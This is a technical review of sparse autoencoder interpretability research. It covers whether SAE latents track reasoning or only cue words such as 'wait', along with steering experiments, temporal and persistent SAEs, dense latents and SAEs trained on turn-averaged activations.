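Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, suggest a way to test whether a fixed list of features exists. They assume that a model builds each representation from at most K "atoms" on such a list. If the atoms occur in enough combinations, no other dictionary can reproduce every representation with fewer active latents, and any smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active latents. A real SAE is probably too small to include every atom, but Peng and colleagues prove that, with suitable sparsity, it should still recover the most common ones.

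This leads to three testable predictions. Many latents should persist in larger dictionaries, SAEs trained on different text should share the atoms common in both texts, and large enough SAEs should contain both broad concepts and their narrower versions. About 70% of the latents in a 4,096-latent SAE had a match in every larger SAE tested. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method. In three hierarchies, including animal species and places, both broad and narrow concepts were easiest to find in the largest dictionaries.

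These results come from text-embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, so they may not hold for single-token activations. They also show only that some latents are robust, which most critics would accept.

If the theory holds for language models, the latents that disappear when the seed changes should mostly be ones that rarely fire. The evidence is mixed. Unstable latents in GPT-2 do fire less often on average, but Paulo and Belrose found that a significant number of unshared latents fire more often than those found in every run. In Pythia-70M, ranking latents by firing frequency alone placed a stable latent above an unstable one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

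## Reasoning latents that respond to cue words

A latent that appears in every training run can still have the wrong label. One dispute over labels concerns reasoning models, language models trained to write out a long series of steps before they answer. These steps contain many words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", so a latent that fires during reasoning may be responding to either the reasoning or the words.

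| Sentence | Would a latent for "wait" fire? | Would a latent for backtracking fire? |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait, that gives 15, and two even numbers can't add up to 15." | Yes | Yes |
| "The shop opens at nine." | No | No |
| "That gives 15. Two even numbers can't add up to 15, so I'll redo the first step." | No | Yes |
| "Please wait by the door until the nurse calls you." | Yes | No |

Both latents behave the same way on the first two sentences, and a researcher who compares typical reasoning with ordinary text will mostly see sentences like these. The researcher can distinguish the latents only by testing them on sentences like the last two.

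### Finding latents through ten words

The claim that SAEs learn reasoning latents comes from Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), whose paper *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* first appeared in March 2025. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open reasoning model. Half of the training text was ordinary chat and half was reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1.

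To find candidates, they compared how often words occur in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and in standard solutions to the same problems. From the words with the largest difference, they removed those that are common in books and chose ten by hand. They then gave each latent a score:

score = near × H^0.7 − elsewhere

Here "near" is the latent's share of all latent activity from two tokens before any of the ten words to three tokens after it. "Elsewhere" is its share on all other tokens. H runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the latent's activity is spread over the ten words. A latent that fires near only one of them, such as "wait", has an H of 0 and would score poorly, unlike a latent for hesitant words in general.

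Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 latents with the highest scores and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The score selects for latents that fire near hesitant words, so their firing there is not evidence that they track anything deeper than the words.

Comparing the reasoning model with its base model, which had not yet been trained on reasoning, gives better evidence. None of the 46 latents had a close match in an SAE trained on the base model and general text, and only 4% had one after further training of that SAE on reasoning text. When the researchers used both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% to 60% had a match. This suggests that the latents reflect something the model learned from its training on reasoning, but that training also taught it when to write "wait".

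### What steering did

Galichin and colleagues next steered the model by adding a latent's decoder vector at twice the latent's highest normal strength. They tried all 46 latents on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. They then took the nine that helped most, plus one that shortened the reasoning, to two harder tests, AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

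| Latent amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per MATH-500 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3,900 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3,600 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4,700 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 3,400 |

The paper's summary reports a 2.2-point gain on MATH-500 together with 20.5% longer reasoning, but these figures come from different latents. Latent 4395 produced the 2.2-point gain with about 5% more tokens, while latent 16778 produced the 20.5% increase in length and a gain of 0.8 points. The latent that helped most on AIME made the reasoning slightly shorter.

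The gains are also small in absolute terms. The largest gain on AIME is four more problems solved out of 30, for the best of ten latents. The MATH-500 gains are probably inflated because the researchers used the same benchmark to choose the latents. Steering does seem to change how long the model reasons, but a latent that only made the model write "wait" more often could have the same effect, because the model would then have to continue from that word.

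### Why a sparsity penalty might keep the cue

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that SAEs are inclined to represent the cue and lose the rest. An earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, had the title *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. They write an activation during reasoning as

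h = av + bg

where v is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and g is the varied content of the reasoning, spread randomly and evenly over many other directions. The numbers a and b set the strength of each part. To isolate the effect of sparsity, they assume that the dictionary already contains all the right directions.

The usual sparsity penalty then reduces every latent's value by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4. The cue drops by 0.2, from 1 to 0.8, and keeps 64% of its squared length. If the content is spread over four directions, its value in each is typically about 0.5, and half of its squared length remains. If it is spread over 100 directions, its value in each is typically about 0.1, which is below the cutoff, and only about 1% remains. Ma and colleagues prove that this share shrinks exponentially as the number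 of directions grows. They also prove a weaker version for TopK, where a fixed number of active latents can cover only a small part of such content.

Here the content disappears because no single piece is strong enough to justify a latent, whereas in absorption a specific latent takes over part of a general one.

The argument assumes that the cue is the only stable part of reasoning. If the model also had a fixed direction for backtracking, the penalty would preserve that direction just as well. Real content is probably not spread so evenly, either. Galichin and colleagues' SAE explained 84% of the variance with 85 active latents, so it can't have lost most of what varies between activations. Ma and colleagues call their model simplified and use it mainly to motivate experiments.

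### Adding the words to ordinary text

For these experiments, Ma and colleagues took 1,000 samples of reasoning and 1,000 of general text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded each latent's highest activation in each sample. They ranked latents by Cohen's d, the difference between the average highest activations on the two kinds of text divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100.

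Their main experiments cover three layers each of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 4B, and layer 19 of the DeepSeek model, for which they used Galichin and colleagues' SAE. With two collections of reasoning text, these seven layers give 14 sets of 100 candidate latents, though some latents appear in more than one set.

The first test inserts a latent's favourite tokens into text that contains no reasoning. For each candidate, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases on which it fired most strongly and added a few of them to 500 samples of general text. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the front or replacing random words, and counted the one with the largest effect. Adding up their results for the 14 sets gives:

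| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) |
| Negligible | Below 0.2 | 364 (26%) |

Ma and colleagues report that inserted tokens activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the set. That range includes small effects, which are weak evidence that a latent is a word detector. A real reasoning latent might also respond slightly to "wait" because the word makes reasoning more likely. The 44% with large effects are stronger evidence.

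For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the paper also compares the activations with those on real reasoning. The candidate latents' mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 with the inserted tokens and 558 on reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the tokens activated a typical latent much less than reasoning did.

The result also varies between models. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 43% to 56% of candidates responded at least slightly, but only 1% to 8% responded strongly.

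### Searching for counterexamples

The second test covers candidate latents on which the inserted tokens had a negligible effect. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received examples of text that activates a latent and proposed an explanation. It then wrote texts that fit the explanation but contain no reasoning, and paraphrased the latent's strongest examples, keeping the reasoning but changing the wording. A text without reasoning counted against the latent if it produced more than half of the latent's highest activation on reasoning, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5% of that activation. Gemini could write five texts of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once three of each kind had counted against the latent.

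Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the 364 remaining candidates this way, and none survived. Nor did any of 117 candidates from Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma 2 models.

Some of the counterexamples are persuasive. One latent in Gemma 3 4B fired on plans for answering a question, but also on directions for tourists who need to cross a jungle and then a river. Another fired on first-person working such as "I should divide the total number of bananas", but not on a paraphrase of a similar problem that still divides 17 sweets between two children and finds that one is left over.

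Other examples are doubtful. The supposedly non-reasoning texts include one in which someone works out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf, which is simple reasoning. One latent fired on a passage in which the writer plans an answer about current AI research. In what appears to be the paraphrase, the writer only reports that generative AI is advancing rapidly. The planning is gone, so a latent for planning should stay at zero there.

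The test is also very strict. A latent that responded correctly to 47 of 50 texts of each kind could still produce the three failures that end the search. The result "0 of 248" therefore means that no latent tracked reasoning reliably under a deliberate search for failures, but it doesn't measure how often the latents are wrong on ordinary text. It would help to run the same search on latents with less disputed labels and see how many pass.

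### Were these the right candidates?

Defenders of reasoning latents can object that Ma and colleagues tested poor candidates. They used the same SAE as Galichin and colleagues but selected latents by Cohen's d, so it is unclear how many of Galichin and colleagues' 46 latents they tested. Their samples were also short. If they kept only the first 64 tokens of each text, as the paper's appendix seems to imply, many would end before any backtracking began. That would fit their most common patterns, which include openings such as "We are given" and "Let's break down".

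The latents found also depend heavily on the choice of reasoning text. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 latents for mathematics problems and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32 latents. A latent for reasoning in general should appear in both lists, so comparing two collections of text seems to find mostly latents that respond to the style of each collection.

Comparing good reasoning with bad reasoning has a similar problem. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), a small set of latents clearly separated the two in Llama-3.1-8B. But 99% of the good solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. Length, the presence of a boxed answer, and a properly closed reasoning block were enough to recover most of the separation.

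Ma and colleagues accept much of this objection, which limits what they can conclude about SAEs. They say reasoning could be spread over many latents, or one latent could combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning. But the original labels are still in doubt, because Galichin and colleagues also chose their candidates by where they fire, and nobody has published the paraphrase test for those 46 latents. Backtracking also relates one step to an earlier one, so SAEs that encode whole passages or steps, as in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), may be better suited to detecting it.

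### When the cue is part of the reasoning

Another reply is that "wait" may itself contribute to the reasoning. A reasoning model takes its own output as input, so writing "wait" can change what it does next. Ma and colleagues agree that words and reasoning are not mutually exclusive.

"Wait" has more than one role, however. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) tracked how likely a model was to give the right answer as its reasoning progressed. The probability often jumped at one point. Before the jump, "wait" usually introduced a new attempt or a doubt, while after it the model was mostly rechecking an answer it had already reached. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average probability of starting a paragraph with "Wait" was 15% in correct solutions and 26% in incorrect ones. A latent that fired on every "wait" would not distinguish these cases.

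Latents that are active just *before* "wait" are more informative, because they can't be responding to a word the model has not written yet. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for these latents with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, trained jointly on a reasoning model and its base model. They steered with the 50 latents that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. Steering with some of them made the model start over, express doubt or finish. With many of those that raised the probability, the model just produced "wait wait wait".

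These examples all continue the same prompt. On 100 mathematics problems, steering with each of four latents made answers 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy stayed near its normal 81% for three of the latents and fell to 61% for the fourth. Some latents therefore seem to affect the reasoning without improving it.

When Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B by amplifying one of their top three latents, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, a larger drop than their description of "minimal changes or degradations" suggests. The drop shows that the intervention disrupted the model, but not that the latent represents reasoning. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports a similarly ambiguous result, in which suppressing supposed reasoning latents also badly impaired the model's formal mathematical notation.

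### Topics and entities

Not every latent with an abstract label fails the way reasoning latents do. Templeton and colleagues had already run small tests of both kinds of counterexample in Claude 3 Sonnet. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired without the English words, and the latent for code errors fired on a typo in code but not on the same typo in ordinary prose.

Ma and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect this difference. A bridge can have one stable direction in the activations, whereas two pieces of reasoning may share little except their phrasing. But a latent labeled as a topic may still detect only a few typical words, so each label has to be tested separately.

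### How to test a label

The same approach works for any labelled latent, with some changes to avoid the problems above:

1. List the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly, and write down the simplest explanation that uses only those tokens.
2. Insert the tokens into unrelated text. Compare the activation with the latent's normal strength on real examples, and insert random tokens as a control.
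3. Write new examples of the concept that avoid the tokens.
4. Write examples that use the tokens without the concept, like "gold fever" for the imaginary "fever" latent.
5. Ask people who don't know the activations to check that the concept is really present in the first group and absent from the second.
6. Fix a threshold in advance, run every example and report both error rates.
7. Train a linear probe for the concept on separate examples and give it the same test. If the probe passes and the latent fails, the activations contain the concept but this latent does not capture it. If both fail, the model may not represent the concept in a simple form at that layer.

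## Training on separate tokens, and SAEs that use word order

If a linear probe finds a concept in the activations but no latent matches it, the SAE's training may be the reason. The leading explanation for local latents is that this training treats every token separately. The standard loss is an average over tokens, and each term depends on a single activation, so shuffling all the stored activations, even across different texts, would not change the loss of a given SAE.

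Suppose ten consecutive tokens come from a passage about genetics. One dictionary represents them with a single latent that fires on all ten, while another uses ten latents that each fire on a different token. If the latents are equally strong and reconstruct the activations equally well, both dictionaries have the same loss. The first dictionary has nine more latents free for other uses, but its loss is no lower for using the same latent across consecutive tokens.

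Many SAE latents stand for words partly because training doesn't reward latents for staying steady across tokens, and partly because the limit on active latents makes topics compete with words. The missing reward doesn't explain this alone, since each activation already carries context from which an SAE could learn a topic latent.

### The independence assumption

In November 2025, Lubana and colleagues gave this argument a formal version by reading the loss as a statement about probabilities. The squared error corresponds to how likely the activations are, given the latents. The sparsity penalty corresponds to a prior, meaning how likely a set of latents is before one sees the data. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

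P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

Here z₁ to z_T are the latents at tokens 1 to T, and R is the sparsity penalty. Under this prior, the latents at each token are drawn independently from the same distribution. The latents on one token therefore carry no information about those on the next, and the expected number of active latents is the same at the start of a text as at the end. Lubana and colleagues derive the same result for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

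Data can override this prior, though. Neighbouring activations are similar, so an ordinary encoder often gives them some of the same latents, which is why Cagnetta and Acevedo could find long runs in public SAEs. The prior does more harm when the SAE has too few active latents to describe everything in the activation.

Suppose the activations near some point can vary in m independent directions, and the SAE allows only K active latents, with K smaller than m. Lubana and colleagues prove that an SAE with low error must then switch to different latents even between activations that are very close together. As long as the same K latents are active, the reconstructions can vary in at most K directions, so they can't match every change in the activations. For example, with one active latent and no constants, each latent can only reproduce points along a single line. Covering a small disc of activations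 around (1, 1) takes many latents, and two neighbouring points may share no active latents.

To find out whether real activations outgrow a fixed L0, the researchers estimated how many directions the activations use at each position in a text. Their measure is

effective number of directions = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of the activations' squared length along the i-th principal direction. If the length is spread equally over k directions, the result is k. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the number rose steadily with position. It stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

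This fits the theory less closely than it seems to. The theorem is about variation around a single activation, but the measure compares activations at the same position in different texts, so it may rise because contexts vary more later in a text. The theorem also assumes low error, while the BatchTopK SAEs in the paper leave 21% to 28% of the variance unexplained and could leave out many of the smaller directions.

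Activations at 500 earlier tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in a later activation, but the weights on those tokens depend on the later activation itself, so one could predict less of it without seeing it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, even 500 random vectors would account for about 22% of an unrelated activation's variance.

### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part:

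x̂ = Dp + Dn

An attention layer computes p as a weighted average of codes from earlier tokens, using the current activation to choose the weights. The method subtracts Dp from the activation, and an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder turns the remainder into n. Both parts use the same dictionary D. The sparsity limit applies only to n, so latents in p that represent a subject continuing from earlier text don't reduce the number available for the current word.

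On web text, the method explains 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. A version with only the predictable part explains 29% to 40%, depending on the kind of text. This is a more conservative estimate of how much of the variance earlier tokens predict, although a single attention layer may miss some of it.

The researchers then separated slow changes in the activations from fast ones. They scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the similarities between tokens in each representation match those in the slow component and those in the fast component.

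| Representation | Agreement with slow changes | Agreement with fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Ordinary SAEs represent the fast component more strongly, but they also retain the slow one. In stories, their codes grouped tokens mainly by word, for example putting occurrences of "and" together, whereas the predictable part grouped tokens by event. In 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with sudden changes of scene, the predictable part was much more similar for tokens in the same event than for tokens in different events.

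Some of this steadiness follows from the design, because a weighted average of earlier tokens tends to change slowly whatever the text is about. The same problem affects a test on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. The predictable part relates the subject, verb and object in almost the same way in this sentence as in the unambiguous "The sailors man the boat". Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the predictable part captures the correct structure, but a part that hardly responds to individual words could give the same result.

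An intervention provides better evidence. The researchers placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighbouring words. The arrangement is arbitrary, so the model can learn it only from the walk. When they replaced the predictable part at the final token with the predictable part for another word, the model's predictions shifted to that word's neighbours in four of nine cases. The same edit with ordinary SAEs essentially never worked. At least some of the slow information therefore affects the model's predictions.

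But the predictable part is spread across around 2,000 dictionary vectors rather than a few readable latents, although together these vectors vary in only 20 to 30 effective directions. Lubana and colleagues apply the usual labelling method only to the novel part, whose latents look much like those of an ordinary SAE. Their results are good evidence that activations contain context that SAEs represent poorly, but they don't identify named concepts in this context.

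The explanation also may not apply to every layer. About four fifths of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, the novel part came to dominate during training. The researchers suggest that a model may discard context it no longer needs as it prepares to predict the next word. If so, an ordinary SAE's assumptions might be right for late layers.

### How a Temporal SAE works

Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAEs, also from November 2025, keep sparse latents but change the training loss. The first 20% of the latents form a "high-level" group and the rest a "low-level" group. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level group must reconstruct the activation by itself, and the two groups must reconstruct it together. A contrastive loss also trains the high-level latents to have similar values on neighbouring tokens and different values across texts.

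Each training batch contains N pairs of neighbouring tokens, usually from different texts. For pair i, let hᵢ be the high-level latents on the later token and gᵢ those on the earlier one. With s for cosine similarity, the main part of the contrastive loss is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(hᵢ, gᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(hᵢ, gⱼ)) ]

The full version adds the same expression with the two tokens' roles swapped. Three simple cases with N = 2 show what it favours:

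| High-level latents | Similarity to the same text's previous token | Similarity to the other text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady within a text, different between texts | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Different on every token | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| The same everywhere | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

A latent that never changes is therefore no better than one that changes constantly. No such term applies to the low-level latents, so they can represent whatever fluctuates. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) notes that Temporal SAEs, like BatchTopK SAEs, still learn to reproduce individual activations, so a Temporal SAE is a token-level SAE with an extra loss term.

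Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK SAEs and with Matryoshka SAEs that had the same 20–80 split.

### What the contrastive loss improved

The main test used MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For each token, probes predicted the exam's subject, the question the token came from, or the word's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better on the subject and the question and lost little or nothing on part of speech. The improvement held for probes that used only a few latents and on two other text datasets, Wikipedia and FineFineWeb.

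The table shows how each change to the training affected the accuracy of probes with five latents on Pythia-160M, which gives some idea of where the improvement came from.

| Change to the Temporal SAE | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each token with a random earlier one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Put half of the latents in the high-level group | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
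| Only penalise changes between neighbours | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The last row shows that steadiness alone is not enough and that the contrast with other texts matters. The first row is less encouraging for the claim about meaning. Comparing tokens that are further apart made the latents much better at identifying which question a token came from, but slightly worse at identifying its subject. The loss seems to train the latents to recognise a particular text rather than its topic, although recognising the text often helps identify the topic.

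On Gemma, the Temporal SAE's high-level latents were also smoother than those of the Matryoshka SAE, scoring 0.10 against 0.15 (lower is smoother). The score is each latent's largest jump between neighbouring tokens divided by the change in the activation, averaged over the latents that fire. Because only the largest jump counts, a latent that switches on once and stays on can get the same score as one that flickers throughout. However, the Temporal SAE also did clearly better on two of three alternative measures, which take account of the whole sequence.

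Averaged over both groups of latents, the Temporal SAE scores 0.13, the same as the BatchTopK SAE. Its low-level latents are less smooth than the Matryoshka ones (0.15 against 0.12). So the dictionary as a whole did not become much steadier. Much of the effect seems to come from sorting steady latents into one group and changeable ones into the other.

Reconstruction was nearly as good as before, but the latents were no easier to label. All three SAEs for Gemma had an average auto-interpretability score of 0.83. On Pythia, the Temporal SAE scored 0.81, slightly below the others at 0.83 and 0.85. These scores are consistent with the probing results, because even a latent that only detects "the" is very easy to label. The evidence for Temporal SAEs is therefore much more about what groups of latents contain than about whether single latents are readable.

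Bhalla and colleagues also applied the SAEs to pairs of chatbot answers in which people had marked the less harmful one, and looked for latents that were more active on the rejected answers. The Temporal SAE's list included "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions", while the Matryoshka SAE's included "specific bicycle components". The Temporal SAE's list also included "transition words and phrases", which led the researchers to find that rejected answers were longer, averaging 49 tokens against 38. Counting tokens would have shown this too, but only if someone had thought to do it. Not everything on the list was high-level. The top latent was labeled "varied text concepts", and "the word the" and "phone numbers" were among the top 15.

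In a steering test with 30 concepts, Temporal SAEs gave a better trade-off between expressing the concept and keeping the text coherent. At a very high strength, steering with a latent for medical case reports still produced a readable account of a 42-year-old smoker, while steering with its Matryoshka counterpart produced a long string of digits. Bhalla and colleagues think latents that normally stay active through a passage are better suited to steering, because steering keeps a latent active at every token. The comparison with a public Matryoshka SAE is less fair, since the text had to express each SAE's own label and the public SAE's labels were narrower. For example, the Temporal SAE's label was "breastfeeding and milk", and the public SAE's was "milk and mastitis in dairy production".

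Other researchers have only partly reproduced the separation between the two groups. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained their own Temporal SAEs and got the same smoothness scores on Gemma, 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the low-level group. On Pythia the order was reversed, with 0.18 for the high-level group and 0.11 for the low-level group. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) reports a test on a prompt that jumps from a soccer goal to a rainstorm and then to a library. The high-level latents followed a less winding path than an ordinary SAE's but barely separated the scenes, with a contrast score of 0.10, compared with 0.02 for the ordinary SAE and 0.20 for pooled activations without any SAE. They also still grouped instances of "and" by word rather than by scene.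 On another prompt with abrupt scene changes, the Temporal SAE's contrast was similarly low, at 0.11. The paper proposes a competing method, which scored 0.66 and 0.65 on the two prompts.

### Is a steady latent a meaningful one?

Bhalla and colleagues assume that meaning changes slowly over a text and that syntax changes quickly. This is often true of topics, but it is easy to think of exceptions:

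| | Stays the same through a passage | Changes from word to word |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The passage is about genetics | "Not" reverses the claim |
| Surface form | The passage is in capital letters | The current word is "the" |

The contrastive loss separates the columns of this table, but the dispute about SAEs is mostly about the rows. A latent for capital letters would do well in the high-level group. A latent for negation would do badly there, even though missing a "not" would make a reader misunderstand the whole sentence. The code-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet could also belong in the right-hand column, since a mistake may span only one token. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* similarly objects that the conceptual latents of ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions.

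The latents that Bhalla and colleagues chose for steering include some apparent exceptions. The paper defines the high-level group as the first fifth of the dictionary, which would include the latent for "words related to Colorado or colon". These words share their first four letters. Latents for vaccines, psychological concepts and "the concept of life" have index numbers that would put them in the low-level group.

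Topic labels also favour slow latents, because every token in an exam question has the same subject. The test for identifying the question is even closer to the training objective, which rewards latents for being alike within a text and different between texts. The improvement in subject probing is stronger evidence that the latents carry more information about topics, because the loss doesn't reward similar latents for two history questions, and even pushes them apart if both questions are in the same batch. But subject probing doesn't test meanings that change within a sentence, and shared vocabulary or formatting could still account for some of the improvement.

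Researchers can let training set the speed of each latent instead of deciding in advance which ones should be slow. Luo and colleagues first checked whether ordinary latents already have different speeds. They measured how strongly later activations still pointed along a latent's decoder vector after it had fired. According to their fitted curves, the effect after 16 tokens was about 41% of the effect after one token in natural documents, and about 8% in a control that joined sentences from unrelated documents. Ordinary latents thus pick up directions that persist with the subject of a document, even though their training ignores token order.

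However, using this persistence hardly improved the reconstruction. When the researchers let each latent's value on the previous token contribute to the current reconstruction, the remaining error fell by 0.6% to 0.9% on Pythia and about 0.4% on Gemma. This correction was limited, because each latent could add only to its own direction. Still, the result suggests that training an SAE to minimize squared error does little to make it use word order, since the current activation already contains most of the information needed for the reconstruction.

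Their Persistent SAE gives each latent a running value:

new value = λ × old value + (1 − λ) × current firing

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, learned separately for each latent. At 0 the latent has no memory, and at 0.9 its value halves in six to seven tokens. Most latents learned a small λ. The researchers list examples from the slowest 1% of latents. The slowest example on Gemma has a λ of 0.92, so its value halves in about eight tokens. On Pythia, the slowest example's value halves in two tokens. A latent that decays this quickly can track a long passage only if it keeps firing.

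The slow latents seem to track topics more often than the fast ones. Some respond to cosmology or population-based cancer research, while typical fast latents respond to the word "white" or to a database command for creating a table. A probe that used the slowest latents first could identify the exam subject nearly as well as one that used latents the researchers had chosen with the subject labels. This supports the link between slowness and topics, and the test didn't require assigning latents to groups beforehand.

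Temporal SAEs encourage latents to fire steadily, but the slow latents fire disproportionately on punctuation and conjunctions. Before the running average is applied, their firing is less smooth than that of fast latents (0.26 against 0.20 on Gemma), so their final smoothness comes partly from the formula. Luo and colleagues suggest that language models collect context at such tokens, as other studies have found. If so, some latents that look like detectors for commas or full stops may be responding to information about the passage that the model stores there.

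The slow latents were also harder to label. Their average auto-interpretability score on Gemma was 0.79, against 0.89 for the fast ones. The score tests where a latent fires, which may reveal little about a topic if the latent fires mostly at commas.

### Latents that fire all the time

Critics also point to "dense" latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, as a sign that SAEs produce noise. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these latents come from the training method or from the activations. They started with an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents did not have this effect.

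Dense latents often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, and each covers only half of the range. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens had such a partner.

Sun and colleagues identified roles for some of them:

- Some track position, such as the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.
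- In early layers, some fire mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and stay off for words like "the".
- Near the end of the model, some promote words that start with a particular letter. These made up 20% of the dense latents at layer 25.
- Another group at that layer lies in directions that barely affect which word comes next. Removing one pair of them changed how certain the model was about its prediction.

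Several of these latents flicker from word to word and would fail a test for abstract meaning, but they reflect something the model represents, and some affect its output. A method that removes flickering latents could therefore make a dictionary look more semantic but describe the model less accurately. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

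One group of latents, in the middle layers, stays active over long stretches of text but has no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair of opposite latents separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer, while in another the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. To test this, the researchers steered the model towards one latent or the other and asked a second language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The answer was unclear in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts.

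Sun and colleagues suggest that such pairs may work like registers, keeping track of whichever idea is current, though they can't rule out a general property that is hard to describe. If the pairs do work like registers, their latents have a specific meaning in each text, but that meaning changes from text to text. The usual labelling method pools snippets from many texts, so it would give these latents a vague label and a low score.

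## Latents that describe whole passages

Temporal SAEs still encode one token at a time. In 2026, two groups instead gave the SAE the average activation of a whole passage. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (June 2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over each turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. They took the turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, and trained a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents on the averages. The SAE's design could stay the same because an average has as many numbers as a single activation. According to Anthropic, part of the motivation was that many ordinary latents are "boring" and respond to syntax or particular words.

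### What averaging removes

Suppose a turn has 100 tokens and its activations contain four things, each in a direction at right angles to the others:

| Content | Tokens that have it | Strength on those tokens | Strength in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "flour" | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| The word "the" | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| The subject is cooking | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| The text is in capital letters | 100 | 2 | 2 |

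On the token "flour", the word accounts for 100 units of squared length and the subject for 4, so an SAE with few active latents would represent the word first. After averaging, the word accounts for 0.01 and the subject still accounts for 4. Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slowly changing part of a signal and weakens the quickly changing part.

However, averaging preserves the capital letters as well as it preserves the subject. Like the contrastive loss of Temporal SAEs, it favours content that persists through a passage, whether or not that content is semantic.

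### A wrong answer

In one conversation, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the chatbot answers 95 instead of 88. The strongest averaged latents on this answer included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". Der and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on the same conversations and added up each latent's activation over the tokens of the answer. The strongest latents by this total were about digits, place values and arithmetic, and none indicated that the answer was wrong.

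Der and colleagues found this example by browsing held-out turns for illustrative contrasts, and they don't show how the latents respond to a correct answer. The examples they list for the first latent are all wrong answers to puzzles of this kind. But if the chatbots in the collection usually get such puzzles wrong, a latent for the puzzle itself would have the same examples and label. The second latent also fires on the claim that 119 is the largest prime number below 100, which answers a different question but has nearly the same form. A simple test would be to change 95 to 88 and see whether the two latents switch off.

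### Complete descriptions and specific ones

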